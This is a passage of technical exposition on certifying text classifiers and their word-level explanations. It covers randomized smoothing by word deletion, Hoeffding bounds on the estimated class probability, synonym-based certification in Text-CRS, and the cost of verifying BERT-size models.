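To see why, use the same random choices with and without the added words. The two inputs to $f$ differ only if at least one added word survives, which happens with probability at most $1-(1-\lambda)^r$. The probability of class $c$ can't fall by more than that. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and four added words, it can fall by at most 0.344, so $p_c(E)$ must exceed 0.844.

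Nobody can compute $p_c(E)$ exactly for a large model, so the program estimates it from samples. If $f$ returns "positive" in 88 per cent of 10,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.861 on the true probability with 99.9 per cent confidence, which is high enough for the guarantee.

The remaining 0.1 per cent is the chance that unlucky sampling produces a false certificate. A correct certificate covers every choice of four added words without exception, whereas an anchor with a precision of 0.95 allows one variant in 20 to change the label. The risk of error can add up during a search, however. If a program tests 25 sets at this confidence level, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 2.5 per cent.

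The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$. The original classifier $f$ may still change its answer when a word is added, so anyone who relies on the certificate has to use $g$ for predictions. This takes thousands of runs per text and may lower accuracy, because at $\lambda = 0.1$ a 25-word review keeps an average of only 2.5 words.

Extending the guarantee to all the remaining words makes this much worse. For a five-word explanation of a 25-word review, $r$ is 20. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.02 makes a guarantee possible, at a threshold of 0.832. But the smoothed classifier then hides all 25 words about 60 per cent of the time, so $g$ is stable but useless because it gives every 25-word review the label that $f$ gives to a blank text.

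The same calculation works for replacements, starting from the full text. If $p_c$ for the full text is above 0.844 at $\lambda = 0.1$, replacing any four words can't change the label that $g$ gives. The replacements can be any words in the vocabulary, so there is no embedding gap. However, the guarantee depends only on how many words change, so it can't show that "brilliant" matters more than "film". Every set of 21 words in a 25-word text would be a robust explanation for $g$.

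Random variants of a text are more likely to keep its meaning if words are replaced only with synonyms. *Text-CRS* (2023) ranks each word's synonyms by closeness and replaces words with them at random. If $\delta$ lists the sizes of the changes to all the words, the smoothed classifier keeps its label whenever $\lVert\delta\rVert_1 \le \mathrm{RAD}$, so a more distant synonym uses up more of the limit. This certifies a whole text against synonym attacks, but it doesn't select an explanation.

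### What is within reach for a BERT-size model

For a text as short as the four-word review, running the model on every permitted version is enough to find a provably smallest explanation. With 15 permitted values per word, this takes under a minute at 1,000 texts per second. This method works for BERT and much larger models, as long as they always give the same answer to the same text.

An eight-word review would take a month at that speed. *SAFER* (2020) points out that certifying a model against word substitutions without information about its structure requires checking every candidate sentence, and their number grows exponentially. A verifier avoids this by using the model's structure, but Shi and colleagues left out BERT in 2020 because it was too difficult to verify tightly. The 2026 tests on TinyBERT were still limited to one freed word.

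A one-pass search with one of these verifiers would return a robust explanation if it kept a word fixed whenever the verifier's result was inconclusive. On a deep transformer, the verifier would probably fail to prove robustness after a few words were freed, unless the perturbation sets were tiny. The explanation would then be close to the full text, with no proof that it was irreducible. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a search.

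*Explaining, Fast and Slow* computed irreducible explanations in its medical text experiment, on what was then the only language benchmark in the verification competition. But the verifier checked only the small classifier that takes a sentence embedding as input. The proof does not cover the language model that Casadio and colleagues used to produce such embeddings, so the result does not explain a transformer's prediction in terms of words.
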